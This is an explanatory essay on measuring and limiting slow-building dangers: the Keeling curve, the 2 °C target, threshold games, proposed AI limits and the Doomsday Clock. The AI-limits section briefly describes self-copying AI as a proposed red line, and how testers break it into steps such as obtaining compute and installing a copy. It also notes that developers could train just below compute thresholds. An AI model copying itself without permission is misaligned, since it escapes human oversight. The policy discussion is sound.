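A slow trend becomes visible only if someone pays for the same measurement for decades, and funders have often been reluctant. According to NOAA's *Carbon Monitoring* (2007), the US Weather Bureau paid for the start of the work in 1957 as part of the International Geophysical Year, a temporary international research programme. In the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024), the historian Spencer Weart traces other support to universities, which contributed money meant for unrelated research; companies, which had developed the instruments for industrial use; and the armed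 forces, which wanted geophysical data for the Cold War. The government only later paid for the work through programmes partly concerned with global warming.

Budget cuts temporarily stopped the measurements in 1964, according to the Scripps CO2 Program, and the published record has a permanent gap of several months. The measurements came under threat again in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because science agencies prefer to fund discoveries, and another year of the same measurement looks like routine work. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009), a history co-written by Keeling's son Ralph, rejects the distinction between research and routine measurement. Keeling's long effort to remove small errors from the measurements was research, and it is why the routine readings are valuable.

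Ralph Keeling took over the Scripps programme after his father died in 2005 and also had trouble funding it. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* describes him running the carbon dioxide work on spare funds while he waited for a decision on a grant. A NOAA official explained that the agency could not simply absorb the Scripps stations into its own budget, because a second network is valuable for its independence.

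The most recent threat was to NOAA's part in the measurements. On 30 June 2025 the Trump administration published a 2026 budget proposal with no money for climate research, and Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the Mauna Loa observatory would lose its funding. Congress instead passed a law in January 2026 that gave NOAA $1.6 billion more than the administration had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

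The administration tried again with its proposal for 2027, which would abolish NOAA's research office and end funding for its climate laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) notes that a House committee voted to keep the office with 2% less money. Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) reports that a Senate committee released a draft bill in November that would also keep it. Neither bill was law at that point. The observatory was open but doing only essential work, because planned renovations were still under way after lava from a 2022 eruption buried its access road.

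If the observatory closed, scientists would still know that carbon dioxide was rising, since many other stations measure it, but they would lose the longest series from a single place. According to UC San Diego, both programmes filled the gap after the 2022 eruption by moving their measurements to the summit of nearby Maunakea until NOAA staff could reach the observatory by helicopter and restart its instruments with solar power.

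### A stock and a flow

Many people who can see that the curve is rising misjudge what it would take to stop the rise. The curve shows a stock, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air at a given time. Emissions are a flow, the amount people add each year. Carbon dioxide builds up like water in a bathtub, which keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, even if someone has just turned the tap down. Oceans and plants act as the drain.

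Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether well-educated adults understand this. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short explanation taken from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. In one version of the task, the students then saw a graph in which carbon dioxide rises slowly to 400 ppm and levels off by 2100, and had to sketch the emissions and removals that would produce it. This required no calculation, because the level can stop rising only when emissions have fallen to match removals.

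About 84% of the students drew something physically impossible. Nearly two thirds drew emissions staying above removals after the carbon dioxide level had stopped rising, which is like expecting the water in a bath to stay level while it fills faster than it drains. Many seem to have assumed that emissions should have the same shape as the carbon dioxide curve, so that steady emissions would be enough to keep the carbon dioxide level steady. Most of the students had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, so the general public is unlikely to do better.

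Sterman and Booth Sweeney think this error helps explain why many people who consider climate change serious are content to wait and see. Waiting would make sense if carbon dioxide fell as soon as emissions did. The experiment gives some support to their explanation, but it did not test whether learning about stocks and flows makes people want earlier action.

Real figures show how large the effect is. One ppm of carbon dioxide across the whole atmosphere contains about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon. Fossil fuels produced 37.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to Olson, and carbon accounts for 12/44 of that weight, or 10.2 billion tonnes. If all of it had stayed in the air, the level would have gone up by

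10.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 4.86 ppm.

The level has actually risen by an average of 2.63 ppm a year in the 2020s. Oceans and plants must therefore be removing about 2.23 ppm a year. (This simplification leaves out the carbon dioxide that people release by clearing forests.) Now suppose emissions suddenly fall by 20% and removals stay the same at first.

| | Emissions (ppm a year) | Removals (ppm a year) | Change in the level (ppm a year) |
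|---|---|---|---|
| Recent years | 4.86 | 2.23 | +2.63 |
| After a 20% cut | 3.89 | 2.23 | +1.66 |
| After a 54% cut | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |

A 20% cut would be an enormous achievement, but the curve would still rise by about 1.7 ppm a year and set a record every May. After ten years the level would be about 17 ppm higher than today, compared with 26 ppm without the cut. Even the 54% cut would hold the level steady only briefly. Oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide because the air contains more of it than they are in balance with. As they gradually approached that balance, they would absorb less, so emissions would have to keep falling towards zero to hold the level steady.

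The cut would also be hard to confirm from a year or two of readings. The level at Mauna Loa rose by 3.33 ppm in 2024 and by 2.23 ppm in 2025, although emissions did not fall. That difference of 1.10 ppm is slightly larger than the effect of a 20% cut. Olson attributes much of the 2024 jump to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, which brought hot, dry weather to the tropics and left forests and soils absorbing less CO2. In 2020 the pandemic reduced fossil fuel emissions by about 5%, which by the same arithmetic would have reduced that year's rise by about a quarter of a ppm, and the annual average rose as usual.

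A government that wants to know whether its own measures have had an effect therefore needs figures for its own emissions.

### Whether the curve founded climate policy

The Keeling curve settled a question that climate policy depended on. In the 1950s many scientists still expected the oceans to absorb most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which would have left little to worry about. Keeling's data showed that a large share was staying in the air. In his history of the subject, Weart describes this as the discovery that global warming was possible, rather than the discovery of global warming itself. The curve doesn't measure temperature, so scientists needed the physics of the greenhouse effect and, later, computer models to connect rising carbon dioxide to warming.

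The dates also count against the larger claim. Johnson's advisers had the data in 1965, but the first international climate treaty came in 1992. By then scientists had better models, a long temperature record and ice cores that showed how much carbon dioxide the air had held in the distant past. The United States had also had a hot, dry summer in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun. It would be hard to separate the curve's contribution from theirs.

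According to Lydgate (2014), the historian Joshua Howe sees the curve as a tragedy as well as a scientific triumph. More than fifty years of research have greatly improved knowledge of the climate without producing a real solution. Reed College (2014), where Howe teaches, describes his book *Behind the Curve* as an attempt to explain why. Part of his answer is that scientists became the main spokespeople for the problem and tended to assume that better knowledge would lead to action. As a result, people often argued about the science when they really disagreed about who should pay and what should change.

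The curve fits Howe's account. Nearly two thirds of its rise since 1959 has come after the 1992 treaty, during the years when the curve was most famous. The curve may still have had some influence, since emissions might otherwise have risen faster. Countries' reluctance to pay for cuts that mostly benefit others is also a strong competing explanation, because it would have slowed action however well scientists had made their case.

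The treaty's wording is the best evidence that the curve shaped policy. The treaty's stated objective is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Governments thus defined their goal by the quantity Keeling had measured, but they did not specify a level. The numerical target they later agreed on was for temperature instead.

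## The 2 °C target and proposed limits for AI

Governments eventually agreed to limit warming to 2 °C above the pre-industrial average. The number had been in circulation since the 1970s, and its supporters had defended it with different arguments over the years.

### How 2 °C became the target

The economist William Nordhaus told IIASA (2019), a research institute in Austria, that he came to the subject during a year there, when the climatologist who shared his office asked whether he knew about climate change. In a 1975 working paper, Nordhaus remarked that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) describes this remark as tangential. The limit Nordhaus used in the paper was a doubling of carbon dioxide, which he offered as a rough guess.

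The past climate could also support a lower limit. *Targets in International Climate Policy* (Otto and Held, 2022) recounts that in 1987 members of Germany's physical and meteorological societies said global temperature had varied by no more than 1.5 to 2 °C since the last ice age, and called for a limit of 1.5 °C.

*Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report for the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), looked at expected damage instead and presented 2 °C as a limit for avoiding the worst effects. But it also warned that even warming above 1 °C might set off rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems. SEI treated the uncertainty as a reason to review the targets regularly.

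The most explicit derivation came in 1995 from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government. WBGU (1995) worked backwards, first deciding how much climate change would be bearable and then calculating which emissions would keep within that. The council reasoned that today's environment had taken shape while the global average temperature ranged from 10.4 °C in the last ice age to 16.1 °C in the warm period before it. It widened this range by 0.5 °C at each end and compared the top with a pre-industrial average of 14.6 °C:

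16.1 + 0.5 − 14.6 = 2.0 °C.

Otto and Held point out that the council gave no reason for the 0.5 °C margin, which makes up a quarter of the result.

The European Union's environment ministers adopted the 2 °C target in 1996, citing the serious risks of greater warming and how fast it would come. When EU leaders revived the proposal in 2005, its supporters cited more specific dangers. *Setting a long-term climate objective*, by the British think tank IPPR, defended 2 °C as an upper limit partly because greater warming could destroy the Greenland ice sheet and raise sea levels by six to seven metres.

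Before the Copenhagen summit of 2009, negotiators were considering limits on greenhouse gas concentrations as well as on temperature. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, a history of the target, argue that negotiators chose a temperature limit partly because it was vaguer. Scientists can say fairly precisely when the air will reach 450 ppm, so a concentration limit comes close to fixing how much carbon countries may release, while a temperature limit left more room to argue. China had proposed energy efficiency as the measure, and many of the most vulnerable countries wanted a limit of 1.5 °C, but the large emerging economies ended up accepting 2 °C.

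The Copenhagen Accord attributed the 2 °C target to "the scientific view". Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues object in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had recommended it. They describe it as a compromise between what policymakers thought was achievable and what policymakers thought was tolerable.

Governments formally adopted the 2 °C target at Cancún in 2010 and agreed to review whether to lower it to 1.5 °C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure, and governments included it on the grounds that it would significantly reduce the risks of climate change.

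### One number, several uses

Sociologists would call 2 °C a boundary object, a term that different groups share but use in their own ways. *Boundary Objects* (2022), a chapter in a book about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), treats it as a leading case. A climate modeller starts from 2 °C and calculates which emissions would give, say, a two-thirds chance of staying below it. A negotiator uses it to express ambition and to justify asking other countries to do more. They can work together for years without agreeing on whether 2 °C is a fact about the climate or a political choice.

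The 2 °C target also stayed the same as meeting it came to look harder. In 1996 the EU paired it with a carbon dioxide concentration below 550 ppm. About a decade later, experts more often associated it with 450 ppm, which would require much deeper emissions cuts. According to Cointe and colleagues, the target was by then too well established for this change to displace it.

More precise numbers have not always lasted as well. In 2007 the IPCC published a box showing that developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40% between 1990 and 2020 to meet the target. Negotiators in Bali used the "Bali Box" as common ground. Then some of the scientists behind it published a matching figure for developing countries, 15 to 30% below their expected emissions. Agreement had been easier without that figure. Critics objected that it was unfair, and the box lost its authority.

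### What a limit adds to a trend

The Keeling curve shows how much carbon dioxide is in the air but not how much would be too much. With a limit, people can tell how close the world is to a level countries have promised to avoid, and how much more they can emit before reaching it.

The second calculation works because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the industrial revolution. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C for every trillion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the part not yet used is the carbon budget. In late 2025 the Global Carbon Project estimated that from the start of 2026 people could emit another 170 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or 1,055 billion tonnes for 2 °C. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last 4 and 25 years.

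The 2 °C budget can also be divided equally among 8.2 billion people, which gives about 129 tonnes each. The average American, who emits roughly 14 tonnes a year from fossil fuels, would use up that share in nine years, while the average Indian, who emits roughly 2.2 tonnes, would take nearly sixty. Countries have never agreed on how to share the budget, but this calculation gives them specific figures to debate.

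### A threshold game

A limit might also help countries cooperate by making clear what happens if they don't. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate.

Each player had €11 to buy up to twenty chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once.

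When everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, players gain by cooperating. If the other nine give 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, each player gets €0.20 from a chip that may cost €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the group is better off if someone buys a €1 chip, but the buyer loses €0.80.

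The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests.

| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In both groups that failed with a known threshold, one player gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, four of the twenty groups bought enough chips to have a small chance of escaping, but none did. The twenty groups proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than the groups with a known threshold, but bought about half that.

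Cooperation recovers only when the uncertainty is very small. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, narrowed the range. No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and 40% of groups succeeded when it lay between 145 and 155.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) made the game more realistic by spreading it over ten rounds. Groups of six had to raise enough money to avert a loss. When players knew they needed $120, 90% of groups raised it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, 30% raised $120. Among groups that started with that range but learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, 70% raised $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference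 between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. The paper also cites earlier research in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

The players were students with equal resources and small sums at stake, whereas countries have unequal resources and far more at stake. The games also show a weakness in the 2 °C target. The target is exact, but nothing in particular happens at 2.0 °C, and nobody can precisely locate the thresholds for the real dangers, such as the loss of an ice sheet. A country that doubts the target marks a real threshold has less reason to pay for staying below it, which may be why negotiators preferred to attribute the number to science.

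### Arguments over the target

In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the policy scholar Pielke reran the German council's calculation with newer data. The IPCC's 2021 report put the last warm period at 0.5 to 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial average. Pielke added the council's 0.5 °C margin to the bottom of that range and got a limit of 1 °C, which the world has already passed. But the middle of the range gives 1.5 °C, and the top gives 2 °C again. Because the limit depends on which value in the range is used, the newer data support the claim that the target is arbitrary better than they support a limit of 1 °C.

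The economist Richard Tol called the target too costly and complained that the EU had cited cost-benefit analysis without having done one that supported 2 °C. The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a longtime member of the German council, replied in an interview with Otto and Held that nobody could do such an analysis properly for the whole world. The other common defence is that a limit is useful even though its exact number is a convention. Richard Betts of Britain's weather service compares the target to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the road, the car and the weather, but drivers still need one number on the sign. This seems right, though it is a better argument for having a limit than for setting it at 2 °C.

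In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* against using temperature as the indicator. They pointed out that the average surface temperature had barely risen for 16 years although the planet was still taking up heat. They wanted governments to track a set of "vital signs", including carbon dioxide concentrations and the heat stored in the oceans.

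Knutti and colleagues reply that each alternative has problems of its own. Records of ocean heat are short and uncertain, and the deep ocean warms centuries after the surface. Concentrations are easy to measure, but the damage doesn't track them closely, since warming would continue for decades after they stopped rising. Surface temperature has been recorded for more than a century and is clearly linked to both emissions and damage. The pause also ended soon afterwards, and the years from 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest on record.

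The social scientist Christopher Shaw objects to how the 2 °C limit was chosen. *The Two Degrees Dangerous Limit for Climate Change* (Geden, 2017), a review of Shaw's book, summarizes his argument that a single global limit hides the fact that some countries face serious harm well before others, and that presenting it as a scientific finding discourages the public from questioning it. Shaw asks who should decide which risks are acceptable. The inclusion of 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement partly answers him, because it shows that small states could use the idea of a limit to demand a lower one. But diplomats negotiated that figure too, and Shaw objects that the public had no say.

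Geden objects that temperature targets let politicians promise an outcome without committing to the steps that would produce it. No government controls the world's temperature, so none has to explain a failure. When Geden wrote, countries' pledges for 2030 pointed to 3 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Geden and the climate policy analyst Niklas Höhne prefer a target of zero emissions, because any government or company can tell whether its own emissions are zero. WBGU's *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014) also recommended reaching zero emissions by 2070 at the latest.

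Schellnhuber accepts that zero emissions may be the better instruction but says that it still needs a deadline, which a temperature limit supplies. There is also some evidence that the limit has affected policy. AirClim (2025), an environmental organisation, reports that it has influenced countries' own targets. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current pledges would lead to 2.3 to 2.5 °C of warming. This is a large improvement since Geden's review, but cheaper solar power and batteries explain some of it, and countries have yet to fulfil their pledges.

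### Passing 1.5 °C

A limit can also lead people to see no point in trying once the world has passed it. Recent temperatures provide a test of this for the lower Paris limit of 1.5 °C. According to WMO, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average, at 1.55 °C, and 2025 was 1.44 °C above it.

Neither year is enough to show whether the world has passed the limit, because the Paris Agreement concerns long-term warming and doesn't specify how to average it. The IPCC uses 20-year averages and dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the limit. If that year is 2029, the measurements needed to confirm it will not be complete until about 2039. To avoid this delay, Betts and colleagues proposed in 2023 averaging the past ten years of measurements with forecasts for the next ten. The EU's Copernicus climate service put long-term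 warming at about 1.4 °C in January 2026 and expected it to reach 1.5 °C by around the end of the decade.

When warming is close to 1.5 °C, small differences in method can determine whether it is found to exceed that limit. Copernicus found that warming averaged more than 1.5 °C from 2023 to 2025, while the WMO, which combines several data sets, found 1.48 °C. Part of the difficulty is establishing the baseline, because few places had reliable thermometers in 1850.

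There was no single moment at which the world passed 1.5 °C, so the public has had no clear date to react to. Fossil fuel emissions rose again in 2025. In October of that year, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that exceeding 1.5 °C was inevitable and urged governments to bring the temperature back down afterwards. This treats 1.5 °C as a level to return to rather than a limit never to be exceeded. Knutti and colleagues had noted years earlier that the target could be read either way.

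The physical evidence shows no point between 1 °C and 2 °C of warming, including 1.5 °C, at which preventing another tenth of a degree stops being worthwhile. Knutti and colleagues estimate that very hot days become about six times as common after 1 °C of warming and more than twenty times as common after 2 °C.

### Limits for AI

Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have proposed several kinds of limit for AI. The table compares them with the temperature limit.

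| Limit | Scale | Who measures it | Would outsiders see it passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C of warming | Degrees, averaged over many years | Several independent scientific groups | Yes, but years late |
| Training-compute threshold | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The developer | Often only by estimating |
| Company's capability threshold | A description of what a model can do or help someone do | Mostly the developer | Only if the company announces it |
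| Red line | Often none, because the forbidden thing either happens or doesn't | Whoever an agreement appoints | Depends on the line |

#### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOP. Its developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information about new models, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

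Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's.

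Meta published those figures, but many companies keep theirs secret. The EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Regulators can ask for documents, but they depend largely on developers to report themselves. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold.

The main weakness is that training compute doesn't reliably indicate a model's ability or the harm it could cause. The same estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model performed about as well as some that were over it. Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. No ratio like 0.45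 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of CO₂ connects operations with harm.

The count of operations starts from zero for each model instead of accumulating in a shared stock, as carbon dioxide does, so there is no global budget to divide. Very few models were over the EU threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Models now routinely pass the threshold, which is acceptable for a rule for selecting models for closer attention but makes it useless as a public alarm. The law lets the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it as risky.

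#### Capabilities

Several companies have instead set thresholds for what their models can do. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. Each company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches one of its thresholds.

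These thresholds are much closer to the harm than a count of operations, but it is harder to tell when a model has passed one. Testers can measure how well a model answers questions about virology, but they can't safely or legally test whether it would enable a novice to build a weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, unlike most of the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

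The companies gave up relatively little by being cautious, since both products still went on sale. A threshold that required a company to stop would be harder to honour, because rivals might carry on. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what follows, so the public learns that the threshold has been passed mainly from the company's own announcement.

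#### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and allowing systems to copy themselves without human permission.

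Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, much as the vagueness of 2 °C helped negotiators. The Bali Box suggests that agreement could become harder once the lines are specific enough to burden particular countries or companies.

Most of these limits are not points on a measured scale. A clear event, like the lake that stopped freezing, can be easier to notice than a gradual rise, but a yes-or-no limit doesn't show when anyone is getting close to it. Self-copying is an exception, because testers can break the task into steps, such as obtaining computing power and installing a working copy, and report how many of them a model completes. Governments could use such results to act before a system managed the whole task.

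Other limits would be hard to check even afterwards. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The limit is clear, but each country's launch procedures are secret, and the two leaders announced no way to verify that either side was keeping to it.

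## The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

The Doomsday Clock presents experts' opinion of how dangerous the world has become as a time of day, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. Experts can offer this opinion even though nobody outside a government can inspect its nuclear launch procedures. Each January a panel announces the time. In January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting so far.

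### From a magazine cover to a panel

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began in 1945 as a newsletter by scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb and wanted to warn the public about it. It needed a cover when it became a magazine in June 1947, so its co-editor asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the bomb physicists, to design one. She first considered the symbol for uranium, but after hearing the scientists argue, she drew a clock to suggest how little time was left to get the weapons under control. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her. Kennette Benedict, a former director of the Bulletin, tells this story in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015).

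The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hand in 1949, from seven minutes before midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin's history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, he consulted colleagues but was responsible for every move until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's directors then took over. Today its Science and Security Board, a group of experts on nuclear weapons, climate and new technologies, sets the Clock.

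Benedict wrote in 2015 that the board met twice a year to discuss events and trends, and that it consulted other experts and the Bulletin's sponsors, who include Nobel laureates. Members looked at numbers such as the count of nuclear weapons and the carbon dioxide level. They also considered whether leaders were trying to reduce the dangers and whether institutions were carrying out what governments had agreed. The board therefore considers the Keeling curve when it sets the Clock, but it has no formula for converting parts per million of carbon dioxide into seconds to midnight.

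| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test; climate change counted for the first time |
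| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear and climate dangers, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers and the collapse of arms control; first setting in seconds |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | The war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and collapsing cooperation |

In 1991 the directors had to put the hand outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. The hand last moved away from midnight in 2010, partly because governments at Copenhagen had agreed to limit warming to 2 °C. At the Clock's 75th anniversary, The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 16 moves towards midnight and eight away from it. The hand has since moved three more times, all towards midnight, bringing the totals to 19 towards and eight away.

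### The 2026 setting and AI

The board explained its latest decision in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It accused Russia, China, the United States and other countries of becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It also noted that New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire, and that three conflicts in 2025 had involved nuclear powers. Its other reasons included record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the usual controls on growth.

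The statement presents AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. The board worries that people could use it to design new pathogens and that it could spread disinformation, which would make it harder to deal with nuclear war or climate change. The board also criticizes the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety. A longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), discusses military uses. The board argues that even if a human always makes the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it could be dangerous for that person to rely heavily on advice from a system nobody can inspect.

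Neither text discusses AI systems escaping human control, or the gradual disempowerment that worries some researchers. By September the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, was calling AI an extremely urgent threat and comparing it to the atomic bomb, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The next announcement is expected in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). Even if the whole board agreed with Holz and moved the hand then, nobody could tell from the setting how much of the move was due to AI.

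### Minutes without a scale

The Bulletin has never said that the Clock's minutes can be converted into a probability of catastrophe. If the risk doubled whenever the time to midnight halved, the world would be 12 times as dangerous at 85 seconds as it was at 17 minutes. A critic in UnHerd treats the minutes as a measure of probability when he complains that in 1998, after India's nuclear tests, the Bulletin implied that the world had become over a third more dangerous. The hand had moved from 14 minutes to nine, a drop of 36%.

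A minute also doesn't seem to represent the same change in danger at different times. In 1949 the hand moved four minutes, or 24 degrees. In 2026 it moved four seconds, or 0.4 degrees, which is too small to see on a magazine cover. The board moved the hand one second in 2025 and asked people to treat even that as a sign of extreme danger.

Each setting also depends on the one before, because the board decides whether the world has become safer or more dangerous and moves the hand from its existing position. The current setting therefore reflects an artist's original choice of seven minutes and 27 later decisions to move the hand. The board mainly compares the world with how it was a year earlier, which is a little like the shifting baseline in fisheries. The direction of a move is easier to interpret than the time itself.

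The clock's settings are also hard to compare across decades. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* points out that the clock stood at three minutes to midnight both in the mid-1980s, when there were about 60,000 nuclear weapons, and in 2015, when there were roughly 16,000. The Bulletin can answer that by 2015 it was also counting climate change, but then the two settings measure different things.

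#### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) recalls that President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis. The next year the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes because the two countries had installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Clock's settings alone would make the early 1960s seem fairly calm.

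Benedict's explanation is that the crisis lasted only ten days, and that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. That is reasonable for an indicator of long-term conditions, which was not meant to track daily news. It is harder to explain why the conditions that produced the crisis had looked safer than those of 1949, when the Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb. One near miss doesn't prove that the seven-minute setting was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But near misses are among the few checks available, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare the settings with.

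#### Fast dangers and slow ones

Since 2007 the Doomsday Clock has used a single time to represent the danger from both nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, and climate change, which does its damage over decades. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, argues that adding climate change, genetic engineering and cyber threats muddled the Clock's message, and doubts that cyberattacks belong in the same category as nuclear war.

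Combining these dangers in one setting makes some sense, because bad relations between great powers make all of them harder to manage. But if arms control improved while AI became more dangerous, the clock's hand might not move. A composite index has the same problem, but its makers can publish the weights to show how much each part contributes. The Bulletin publishes separate essays on each danger but only one clock setting for all of them.

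#### Running out of room

The closer the Doomsday Clock gets to midnight, the less room it has to show further bad news. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, in Scientific American, raised this objection when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, and asked whether the Bulletin would have to start moving it in seconds. Five years later, the Bulletin did. If the Clock moved four seconds closer every year, it would reach midnight in about 2047. The board presumably wouldn't survive a real midnight to announce it, so it will have to make smaller moves, stop moving the hand forward, or find a reason to move it back, where there is plenty of room.

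### Metaphor or measurement

The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the Clock a political stunt. He points out that it stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis but at five in 2007, a much calmer year. He also objects to its purpose. *What is the Doomsday Clock?* (Atkins, 2023) reports that the Bulletin's first editor wanted to "frighten men into rationality".

The Bulletin answers that the Clock is a metaphor. Benedict wrote that it is not a forecasting tool and compared the board to a doctor, who reaches a judgement after looking at test results and talking to the patient. Her successor, Rachel Bronson, told the *Washington Post* that the Clock was "not a model spitting out a number", a remark quoted in The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*. In UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Alexandra Bell, who now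 runs the Bulletin, calls the Clock a metaphor for the amount of danger and a call to action.

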